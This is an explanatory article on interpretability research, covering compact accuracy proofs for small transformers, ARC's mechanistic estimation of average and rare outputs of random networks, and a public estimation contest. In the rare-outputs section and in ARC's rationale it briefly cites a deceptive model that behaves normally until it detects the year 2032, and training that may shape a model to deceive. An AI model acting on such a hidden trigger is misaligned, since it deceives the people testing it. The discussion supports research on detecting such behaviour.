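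Sub-cubic proofs do not check every possible third number. Because attention depends mainly on a number's size, the program can group all numbers that are at least some gap g below the largest and assume that each has the worst effect that any of them could have. It counts sequences in which a smaller number is less than g below the largest as errors. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the gaps were usually between 1 and 5, and the sequences counted as errors made up about 7 percent of the total.

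These proofs also have to find the worst case of a sum without trying every combination of its variables. The obvious method is to find the worst case of each term separately:

min f(x, y) + min g(y, z) ≤ min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)]

The left side is a valid lower limit, but it can be far too low because the two terms may reach their minimums at different values of y. Suppose f is 5 or −5 depending on y, and g is −f. The sum is always zero, but the separate minimums add up to −10. If g depends mostly on y, the program can get a much better limit by moving g's average for each y into the first term before taking the minimums. This step raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same amount of computation.

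The shortest proofs don't multiply out the attention table at all. They keep its strongest patterns, which are easy to calculate, and put an upper limit on everything else. Some of them treat the direct path similarly. Gross and colleagues tried ten ways of handling the rest of the attention table and five ways of handling the direct path, each with and without the averaging step. With the brute-force and cubic proofs, that makes 102 strategies. The main results, averaged over the 151 networks and with FLOPs rounded to powers of two, were:

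| Proof | How the program saves work | FLOPs | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | It doesn't | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks at most three distinct numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Groups the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without averaging | Groups the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank attention | Also approximates the attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
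| Low-rank attention and direct path | Approximates both | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic attention | Limits the attention error from the separate matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | Does this for both | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof avoids almost all the computation and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by 25 points. After that, the guarantee keeps falling while the FLOPs stay about the same, because the researchers never found a way to shorten the part of the proof about copying, which accounts for most of the computation at this size. The lower rows still isolate what happens to the guarantee when a program may not multiply the matrices together.

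The proofs' advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes 2²⁹ FLOPs and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4 percent. The researchers estimated the true accuracy by sampling, at about 99.5 percent.

Proof length measures understanding well only when combined with the bound. Across all 102 strategies, those that use more understanding tend to give worse guarantees, because the researchers used the understanding to shorten the proofs and each approximation weakened the guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the relationship reverses. The closer a network's attention table is to a single pattern, the better the guarantee from a single-pattern approximation.

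### Structureless noise

The researchers attribute the weak guarantees mainly to what they call structureless noise. After they removed the strongest patterns from the four matrices behind the attention table, the remaining entries looked random. In the network they studied most closely, these remainders changed the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. That is small, because the score rises by about 7 each time the number increases by one. But it is hard to prove that the effect is small without multiplying the matrices, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

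The program gets a limit of 10.7 if it multiplies the four remainders together and measures how far the product can stretch a vector. Measuring each matrix separately and multiplying the results gives a limit of about 43. This method assumes that each matrix stretches most in the same direction as the next, which is very unlikely for random matrices. A faster method that uses only the overall size of each matrix gives 2,732, and the best method that takes time proportional to the number of weights gives 97.

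A limit of 97 means the program can't rule out noise large enough to cancel a lead of 13. The largest number leads every smaller one by 14 or more in only about 40 percent of sequences, so a guarantee of around 30 percent is unsurprising.

A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically sum to about 0.3, but they would sum to 10 if they all had the same sign. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it shows why that can't happen, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short argument for this exists. The noise in their network also wasn't perfectly random. When they replaced the remainders with random numbers from a similar distribution, the largest effect was typically about 1.31, so the real value of 1.85 is unusually high. They think this is because larger errors do less harm on large numbers, which usually have a bigger lead.

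The gap between true and guaranteed accuracy is best read as an upper limit on the residue, the part of the network's behavior that the explanation doesn't account for. For the last proof in the table, the gap is about 72 percentage points. It is only an upper limit because some of the gap comes from crude inequalities rather than missing understanding, as the effect of the averaging step shows.

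### What the guarantees cost

All of these proofs take more computation than a single run. Each network has about 8,300 weights, so by the rule of two FLOPs per weight per token, running it on four tokens takes about 2¹⁶ FLOPs. The cubic proof uses as much computation as about 500 runs, and the shortest proofs as much as about 32. A cleverer proof is unlikely to take less computation than a run, because a valid guarantee has to account for every weight.

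By the same arithmetic, the published figure for brute force looks too high. Dividing 2⁴⁷ FLOPs by 2²⁴ sequences gives 2²³ FLOPs per sequence, over a hundred times what a run should need. An efficient program could probably test every sequence with about 2⁴⁰ FLOPs. The cubic proof would then use about 30,000 times fewer FLOPs than brute force, instead of 4 million times fewer.

The cubic proof compares less favorably with random sampling. With the same compute, a tester could run the network on about 500 random sequences. If the network got them all right, the tester could be 95 percent confident that its accuracy was at least 99.4 percent, which is closer to its true accuracy than the 95.3 percent the proof guarantees. The proof's advantage is that its bound on accuracy across all 16.8 million sequences is certain. It also identifies groups of sequences on which the network is always right,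 so someone who expects a different mix of inputs can recalculate the guarantee without running the network again.

On those sequences, anyone can predict the network's output by finding the largest number, which takes three comparisons. This is much less work than a forward pass, and the proof ensures that the prediction is right. But the prediction comes from knowing the task, which the researchers chose. Interpretability only made it easier to verify that the network performs that task. Nobody has a comparably simple and complete description of what a language model should output.

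Proof length also leaves out the work of finding the proof. For instance, the straightforward way to choose the gaps g takes longer than brute force, but the proof includes only the computation that checks the chosen gaps. But the general argument and the programs worked on all 151 networks and on another 604 trained with longer sequences or larger vocabularies, so much of the human work didn't have to be repeated.

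### Modular addition as numerical integration

The Max-of-K networks have no multilayer perceptrons, whose nonlinear functions are harder to summarize than attention. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a multilayer perceptron in a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles, like positions on a clock face. They had described the perceptron's inputs and outputs, but had checked their description by running it on every input and hadn't explained how the perceptron works.

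The perceptron has 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues found that each responds mainly to a wave of one frequency k, and that its phase φ (how far the wave is shifted) doubles between the neuron's input and output. Together the neurons approximate an integral, with φ running from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the sum of these areas approximates the integral.

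This reduces the question of how well the perceptron works to how well a set of rectangles approximates a known curve. The program can calculate a limit on the error from the widths and positions of the rectangles, without going through the 3,481 pairs of inputs. This takes time proportional to the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers. For the network's four main frequencies, the proven limits on the relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the true errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Any limit below 1 is better than nothing, but these are 11 to 16 times the true errors. The calculation assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors never cancel, although an overestimate in one place partly offsets an underestimate next to it. Yip and colleagues know about this cancellation but have no efficient way to calculate it.

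The result extends to many other networks, but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 in total, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. The integral was a good approximation for 82 percent of the frequencies in those 100, with a median error bound of 0.40. These bounds apply to the perceptron's output and don't guarantee the whole network's accuracy.

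### Testing rival explanations

Proofs can also help when two explanations of the same network both look plausible. Researchers have proposed two such explanations for networks that learn to combine permutations. Given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, the network has to find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks turn permutations into matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues later argued that the neurons instead sort permutations into classes called cosets and rule out wrong answers class by class.

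In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each of the two teams had seen part of a larger structure. In their account, the neurons compare pairs of points from a symmetrical arrangement, such as the corners of a tetrahedron, and permutations only swap these points around. Because of this symmetry, an ideal version of the network assigns the same confidence to every correct answer, so a program can check it with a single forward pass. The program then calculates how far the real network's outputs could be from the ideal ones, and certifies each input where the difference is too small to change the answer.

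The researchers trained 100 networks and wrote two kinds of accuracy proof, one based on the coset explanation and one on their own. The coset proof could not guarantee accuracy above 0 percent for any network. The new proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. This speed advantage should grow with the number of permutations, because brute force takes time proportional to the cube of that number, while the new proof takes time proportional to its square.

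For about half the networks, the new proof also guaranteed nothing, and many of these networks turned out to have a different internal structure. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others a quantity that should have been the same for all pairs varied. The researchers learned from the failed proofs that they understood these networks less well than they had thought. Experiments that changed the networks' activations were worse at distinguishing between explanations. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's experiments on a network that couldn't be using the coset algorithm, the effects were in the same direction as before.

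A strong guarantee is good evidence for an explanation, but a weak one is much poorer evidence against it. The neurons do sort permutations into cosets, but this observation didn't improve the guarantee because it left too much unspecified. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset explanation into a proof. There is no mechanical way to turn an informal explanation into the best proof it could support.

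### Deeper networks

All these networks have one layer, and structureless noise should be worse with more. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for the way error limits accumulate:

limit after layer l = Kₗ × (limit after layer l − 1) + new error in layer l

Kₗ is the most that layer l can magnify a difference between two inputs. If every layer can double a difference and adds a new error of 0.01, the limit on the total error is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty. Real errors may stay small, because a layer doesn't magnify every difference by the maximum. But a proof can use this only if it shows that the errors are small in the directions that the layer magnifies most.

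The same paper outlines a way to write such proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network that learns a single set of features for reconstructing the activations in many layers. A general recipe could in principle turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model, without a new argument for each task. In practice the error bounds are too large to guarantee anything about a full model, though they are small enough to guarantee something about a single perceptron layer. In a 33-million-weight model that writes stories, replacing a perceptron's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90 percent of the perceptron's contribution to performance in the first layer but only 13 percent in the last. These are measured averages, so worst-case assumptions can't be the only reason depth causes problems.

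Other recent proofs cover small regions of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) start with a sentence and a region of activations around it, meant to cover versions of the sentence with synonyms. They then prove a limit on how much a layer of a language model can differ from an interpretable replacement anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the limit was higher in later layers. The largest differences they found also grew, so the later replacements really are less accurate. Retraining one replacement with the proof in mind lowered its limit by about 90 percent, which suggests that some of the error is avoidable. But the method handles each layer separately, because current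 verification programs can't follow a region of inputs through the whole model.

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what the noise typically does. ARC, which funded their research, also prefers this approach because it expects provable guarantees to be unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* presents the proofs as a useful step toward explanations that support estimates without guarantees. For the noise in the Max-of-K network's attention scores, such an estimate might be about 1.3, the typical value for random matrices. That is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than the proven limit of 97 is.

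## Estimating a random network's average output from its weights

An estimate of what noise typically does comes without a guarantee, so ARC judges it by comparing it with random sampling. The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can always estimate its average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same computation. ARC's researchers have proved a version of this for wide, untrained networks with random weights. On some of these networks, their method needs less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling does.

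### What the principle requires

The full statement concerns a network with two inputs: a context c, which sets the question, and a random input x to average over. For each network design, there should be a single estimating program. For each set of weights, there should be an explanation at most a constant times as long as the weights themselves. Given the weights, the explanation, a context and an error tolerance ε, the program has to meet two numerical conditions:

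time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time of one forward pass

average squared error ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

Both averages are over randomly chosen contexts. If ε is 0.01, the program can run for about as long as 10,000 forward passes, and its squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of the variance.

Sampling with 1/ε² runs already meets both conditions without any explanation of the network. The conjecture is interesting only because it also requires the program to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined.

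In practice, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) relies on the rule against assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) extends this rule to every part of a network. Suppose a simple argument leads to an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the program then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic program is allowed to correct its estimate only for the hundred inputs it has checked, so if inputs are 100 bits long, its new estimate is 100/2¹⁰⁰, or practically zero. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, but the program can't answer 1 until it has that explanation.

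ARC has this rule because training selects networks for appearing to behave well, and a network could behave well on every input anyone has tried and badly on others. For the same reason, the program can't treat two neurons as correlated in general just because they rise and fall together in a hundred runs.

A problem from number theory shows how the rule can help. Give each whole number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. A sampler could estimate the average score by checking 1,000 random numbers, with a typical error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator could start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are independent. It would then divide the sum of the scores it has checked by 2³⁰ instead of 1,000, so its estimate would stay within a millionth of zero. This estimate is much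 better, because mathematicians have proved that the average approaches zero as the range grows.

The estimator can pick its 1,000 numbers at random, since the rule restricts only what it infers from them. The estimator can also be badly wrong if its starting assumptions are wrong. In that case, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that someone could supply a better argument as the explanation. A mechanistic estimate may also be very crude. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of tiny trained models, gives the example of guessing that a model is right 10 percent of the time because it chooses between ten numbers. So an estimate's accuracy has to be judged against the computation it took.

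Most interpretability researchers want a partial understanding that people can use, while ARC wants a complete one that an algorithm can use, even if nobody can read it. ARC limits the explanation to roughly the network's size, partly to rule out a table of answers. It also hopes to build the explanation during training, updating it about as quickly as the weights. Finally, ARC thinks it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more structure than its own size allows it to express, though this is a philosophical expectation that nobody has proved.

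### Structure and unexplainable randomness

In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, and using this fact reduces the number of runs needed from 10¹⁸ to about 3 million. The explanation includes the conditions and their independence, but not their probabilities. Finding those by running the network is ordinary sampling, so the estimate isn't fully mechanistic.

ARC gives another example that separates structure from randomness more carefully. A circuit takes 100 random bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its average output should be 0.5 according to a simple argument, but is actually about 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs, and the question is how a mechanistic estimator could do as well.

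The difference may arise because several parts of the circuit use the same bits. For example, a small circuit might output 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so treating them as independent gives an average of 1/16. The correct average is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three bits are 1. If an explanation includes the fact that the halves share x₂, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

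The output may also depend only on the first 10 bits, with the circuit happening to output 1 on about 502 of their 1,024 combinations instead of 512. If the outputs were coin flips, the count would typically differ from 512 by about 16, so a difference of 10 is consistent with chance. ARC calls this unexplainable randomness. In this case, the explanation should identify which 10 bits matter, and the estimator should use its time to check their combinations.

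If the estimator has time to check only 512 combinations, it can assume that the rest are split evenly. Averaged over many circuits of this kind, its squared error is 0.25 × 512/1,024², or about 0.00012. Sampling with 512 runs gives 0.25/512, or about 0.00049. Knowing the structure therefore reduces the squared error by a factor of only four, though with twice as much time the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations and have no error.

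This is why ARC conjectures only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. When a network's behavior depends on many effectively random facts, there may be a range of amounts of compute at which no method does much better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that does well enough in these cases will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but the principle doesn't imply this.

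### Describing activations with cumulants

Networks with random weights are the natural place to start, because they contain no structure to explain and because every network begins training with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case in a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step.

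Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons with n neurons in each layer and L hidden layers. They drew each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n and used independent Gaussian inputs. The task is to use the weights of one particular network to estimate the average of each output over all inputs. Much of the earlier theory on random networks instead fixes the input and averages over possible weights.

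Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. The description consists of cumulants. A first-order cumulant is the mean of one activation, and a second-order cumulant is the covariance of two, or the variance if both are the same. A third-order cumulant is the average product of three activations' deviations from their means. From the fourth order on, the definition also subtracts whatever the lower orders already account for. For a single activation X, that gives:

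fourth cumulant = average of (X − mean)⁴ − 3 × variance²

More generally, the average of any product of activations equals a sum over all the ways to divide them into groups, where each term is the product of the groups' cumulants. For two activations, written with κ for a cumulant, this is:

average of XY = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

All cumulants above the second order are zero for a Gaussian distribution. In a wide random network, the input to each neuron is a sum of many small contributions, so by the central limit theorem it is close to Gaussian. The low-order cumulants therefore describe the activations almost completely, and the higher ones shrink as the network gets wider.

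Passing the cumulants through a weight matrix is exact. If W is the matrix, μ the list of means and Σ the table of covariances, then:

μ becomes Wμ

Σ becomes WΣWᵀ

Cumulants of order k need k copies of W. Their table has nᵏ entries, and updating it takes about nᵏ⁺¹ operations.

The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is harder because its output isn't a weighted sum. Wu and colleagues use a Hermite expansion, which rewrites a function as a sum of polynomials chosen for a Gaussian input with a given mean and variance. Cutting the sum short gives the best approximation of that degree for inputs from that Gaussian. The first coefficient, h₀, is the function's average output. The next, h₁, is its average slope, and h₂ is its average second derivative. If the inputs to two neurons are jointly Gaussian with covariance C, then:

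covariance after the ReLU = h₁h₁′C + h₂h₂′C²/2 + h₃h₃′C³/6 + …

The primes mark the second neuron's coefficients. If both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the expression equals 0.25C + 0.08C² plus very small terms. Two different neurons in a random network of width 256 typically have a covariance around 0.06, so the second term is about 2 percent of the first and the algorithm can drop it.

This approximation doesn't work for a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, because C is then 1 at any width. The first term gives 0.25, while the true value is 0.34. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such repeated terms separately, using expansions of powers of the ReLU. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one extra number that summarizes the repeated terms of the next order. Without these two corrections, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider,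 and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### A worked example

A network with two Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons is enough to show the calculation. The neurons receive x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.6. The network applies a ReLU to each value, subtracts the second result from the first, and applies another ReLU to the difference. The goal is to find the average final output.

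K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. With K = 1, it tracks the means and the average variance, and treats different neurons as uncorrelated. With K = 2, it tracks the full covariance matrix. Both versions use the fact that when a ReLU's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its output averages 0.399s.

| Quantity | K = 1 | K = 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
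| Mean of each hidden activation | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each hidden activation | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.341 |
| Covariance of the two | 0 | 0.150 | 0.180 |
| Variance of their difference | 0.682 | 0.382 | 0.322 |
| Average final output | 0.329 | 0.246 | 0.178 |

For K = 2, the covariance is the first term of the expansion, 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.150. The variance of the difference is then 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.150 = 0.382. Multiplying its square root, 0.618, by 0.399 gives an average output of 0.246.

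Tracking the covariance helps, but the estimate is still 38 percent too high. Even with the correct covariance, it would be 0.227. Most of the remaining error comes from the difference not being close to Gaussian. Both hidden neurons are off for about 35 percent of inputs, which makes the difference exactly zero and produces a spike that a Gaussian doesn't have. In a wide network, the last neuron would add up hundreds of activations, which would smooth out such spikes. For this network, sampling needs only about 28 random inputs to match the accuracy of K = 2.

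### The speedup and its conditions

For wide networks, the squared error is proportional to 1/nᴷ, where K is the highest order. Wu and colleagues choose the smallest K that makes 1/nᴷ no larger than the target ε², and the basic algorithm takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. Because K must be a whole number, a target just below 1/nᴷ⁻¹ requires order K. In this worst case, the basic algorithm takes about n²/ε² operations, the same as sampling, which needs 1/ε² passes of about n² operations each.

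To beat sampling, the researchers store the cumulants more compactly. A table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has about 17 million entries, but the algorithm can represent it with factors that take up only about n² numbers and work with these directly. The same trick applies to higher orders, and it reduces the time by a factor of n without changing the answer:

sampling: about n²/ε² operations

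factorized cumulant propagation: about n/ε² operations

Wu and colleagues proved this for networks with independent Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers, as the width n grows. The error is averaged over random choices of the weights, so some individual networks could have much larger errors. The target ε² must be at most about 1/n², but it can't shrink faster than every power of 1/n. The proof also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, though the researchers think they could extend it with more work. Since the theorem describes what happens as n grows and leaves out constant factors, it doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width.

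None of this takes less computation than a single forward pass. For a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers, the published operation counts imply that K = 1 takes about as much computation as two forward passes and K = 2 as much as several hundred.

### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs to find its true average output. They then compared four versions of their algorithm with sampling, using the same number of FLOPs for each comparison. With 2 hidden layers and a width of 256, the factorized versions had squared errors around 1,000 times lower than sampling. With 4 hidden layers, their squared errors were around 10 to 100 times lower. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithms did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

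The researchers also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random sampling. It improved on random sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, so a better sampler would have reduced the algorithms' advantage somewhat but not eliminated it at low depth.

Unlike sampling error, the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Going from 4 layers to 8 should then multiply the squared error by about 16 when K is 4. The factorized version's computation also grows with the square of the depth, while sampling's grows linearly. Together, these effects should reduce the advantage over sampling by a factor of about 32, enough to turn a moderate gain into a loss. Greater width would eventually restore the advantage. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants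 can make the estimate worse.

Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error becomes very small. ARC has since opened a related problem to the public. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) specifies networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers for the first round.

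The FLOP counts are also based on a more efficient implementation than the one the researchers had. Cumulant tables are symmetric, so the same value appears in many places, and the existing code recalculates it each time. Wu and colleagues left these repeated calculations out of their counts. In measured running time on graphics chips, the algorithms still beat sampling for networks with 2 hidden layers, but they generally did less well against sampling than they did in FLOPs. The researchers attribute this mostly to a small share of the operations that ran in slow Python code. They expect better programming to fix this, which seems plausible, but they haven't shown it.

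### Rare outputs

The results on rare events matter more for ARC's purposes. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such an event could be too rare to appear in any test sample and then become common when conditions change. Hilton's group has also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models, but the random networks allow a cleaner comparison.

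Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used networks of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and ran cumulant propagation with K set to 3, which took about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. When the probability is below about 1 in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation's relative error was under 30 percent even for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need about 6 million runs for that accuracy, roughly a thousand times as much computation.

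A stronger competing method used samples to measure the mean, variance and third cumulant of the input to the final step, then calculated the probability from those. It came second to cumulant propagation, and a similar method that used only the mean and variance came third. So the third cumulant was useful, and calculating it from the weights was more accurate than measuring it from samples. The advantage faded at still lower probabilities, and at around 1 in 57 million no method did much better than guessing zero.

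These events are rare because several ordinary random quantities all have to be somewhat large. A deliberately trained backdoor would be a different kind of event, and the experiment doesn't test whether the method would detect one.

### Training on the estimates

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, researchers can also use them to train a network. Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would change the estimated loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Wu and colleagues tested this with distillation, training a small "student" network to imitate a random "teacher". Both networks had 4 hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide in the teacher and 8 in the student.

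The algorithm treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice. It estimated the average squared difference between their outputs from the means, variances and covariances. The baseline was ordinary training with 36 random inputs per step, which used a similar number of FLOPs. After 256 steps, both methods had produced a student that partly imitated its teacher, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

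The researchers suggest two reasons. The first is that their accuracy guarantees apply to random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. The second is that a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors can accumulate, while random sampling errors tend to cancel over many steps.

ARC cares about training on mechanistic estimates because ordinary training may never encounter a dangerous event that happens once in a billion inputs, in which case the model isn't trained to avoid it. A good mechanistic estimate would include that event in the loss from the start. But this test measured average imitation error on tiny networks, so it shows only that training on the estimates can work.

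### Moving beyond random weights and known inputs

Two assumptions keep these results from being practical. The first is that the weights are random. The Alignment Research Center explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, in which case an algorithm that drops all high-order cumulants will give bad estimates. The hope is that an explanation of the network could be used to choose which ones to keep, but this has proved difficult even for tiny trained networks.

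The other assumption is that the inputs follow a known formula. Nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot, so researchers would have to learn their distribution from examples. The Alignment Research Center accepts sampling for this purpose because, in its view, training may have shaped a model to deceive people, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so.

Calculation can still help here. Suppose the inputs are single numbers from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and an unknown mean that is actually 0, and a network outputs "yes" if its input exceeds 2. Running the network on T examples and counting how often it outputs "yes" gives a squared error of about 0.022/T. Someone who understands the network could instead use the examples to estimate the mean and then calculate the answer from the formula for a Gaussian, which lowers the squared error to about 0.003/T. The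 calculation works because the family of possible distributions is simple, and ARC has spent very little time on realistic ones.

### A stronger conjecture and its counterexample

ARC has found mechanistic estimators for several random problems besides neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes a general approach that alternates between carrying out one part of the calculation exactly and simplifying the result so that the description doesn't keep growing. Its applications include estimating how many solutions a random 3-SAT problem has and how often all the neurons in a random one-layer network are active at once.

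Results like these raised the possibility that mechanistic estimates can always do strictly better than sampling. ARC stated this in terms of cumulative squared error. The idea is to add up a method's squared errors for a budget of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, the total is:

variance × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum grows slowly, reaching about 14 times the variance after a million terms, but it grows without bound. For the total to be finite, a method's squared error has to fall slightly faster than 1/k, where k is the number of runs that would use the same amount of computation. This is a logarithmic speedup. In the circuit where only 10 bits matter, checking the combinations one at a time gives a total of about 0.125, because the error reaches zero after 1,024 runs.

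The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported several problems for which this is true in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. One is estimating the fraction of possible solutions that satisfy a random list of logical conditions. Another involves multiplying and summing large tables of random numbers. A third is estimating the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations, where the conjecture holds even when an adversary chooses the operations.

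The same note reports that the conjecture fails in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample during a collaboration with ARC, which verified it in Lean. In the counterexample, a long chain of random maps moves each input from state to state, and the output depends only on which half of the possible states the input ends in. Strictly speaking, this refutes a version of the conjecture that counts how many values an estimator looks up. Refuting the original, which counts all computation, may require an extra assumption about which problems are hard, but Hilton and colleagues consider the original very likely false.

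The matching sampling principle is weaker, because it only requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling, up to a constant factor in time. It can hold even if no estimator can achieve the extra logarithmic gain on some computation. ARC's researchers concluded that the counterexample is a real obstacle to the stronger conjecture but doesn't refute the weaker principle, and is only a small reason to doubt it.

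The failure does remove one way to make the principle precise. Sampling meets the principle's two numerical conditions but has an infinite cumulative squared error. If a finite cumulative error had always been possible, researchers could have searched for estimators with that purely mathematical property instead of relying on an informal idea of what counts as mechanistic. AI systems are also much better at working with formal targets than informal ones. The property would still have been an imperfect substitute, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often have it and aren't mechanistic. ARC still sometimes uses it as a rough guide when it asks AI systems to look for new estimators.

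## An open contest to beat sampling

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation. Entrants in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge received the weights of a random ReLU network and a budget of FLOPs. They had to estimate the average activation of every neuron over random Gaussian inputs, using any method, including running the network and averaging. Hilton and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. In the first main round, sampling mostly won. After the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, cumulant methods did far better than plain sampling.

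### Budgets and scoring

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (both 2026) give the network sizes and budgets. The other columns are calculated using two FLOPs per weight.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | FLOPs per pass | FLOP budget | Budget in passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1.05 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 64,850 |
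| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 4.19 million | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 64,850 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 33.6 million | 2⁴¹ (2.2 × 10¹²) | 65,536 |

In each round, an entrant could use the computation of about 65,000 forward passes. The contest therefore tested whether knowing the weights can replace thousands of runs, not whether anyone can predict an output with less work than a single run. The organizers calculated the reference answers by running each network about a billion times.

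Only the last layer counted toward the score, and lower scores were better:

score = squared error × max(0.1, share of the budget used)

Doubling the number of sampled runs halves the squared error but doubles the share of the budget used, so plain sampling gets the same score with 10,000 runs as with 60,000. In Phase 1 that score was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. An entry that used at least a tenth of the budget and got a tenth of that score therefore needed about a tenth of the computation that plain sampling would need for the same accuracy.

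A contest like this can show the best that many motivated people, most of them working with AI systems, managed under one way of measuring compute. One participant found that this measure counted only about half the compute that one operation actually used, reported the flaw, and didn't select the entry that exploited it. The contest can't show whether any of the methods would work on a trained network, since all the weights were random.

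### Cumulant propagation at depth 32

AIcrowd wrote in its Phase 2 announcement that the best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling". It didn't explain why, but many participants published write-ups, usually under their usernames. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by one of the participants, summarizes dozens of forum posts and reports. These are a selected sample. Another participant counted 864 submissions that had scored better than their own, and almost none came with a public explanation.

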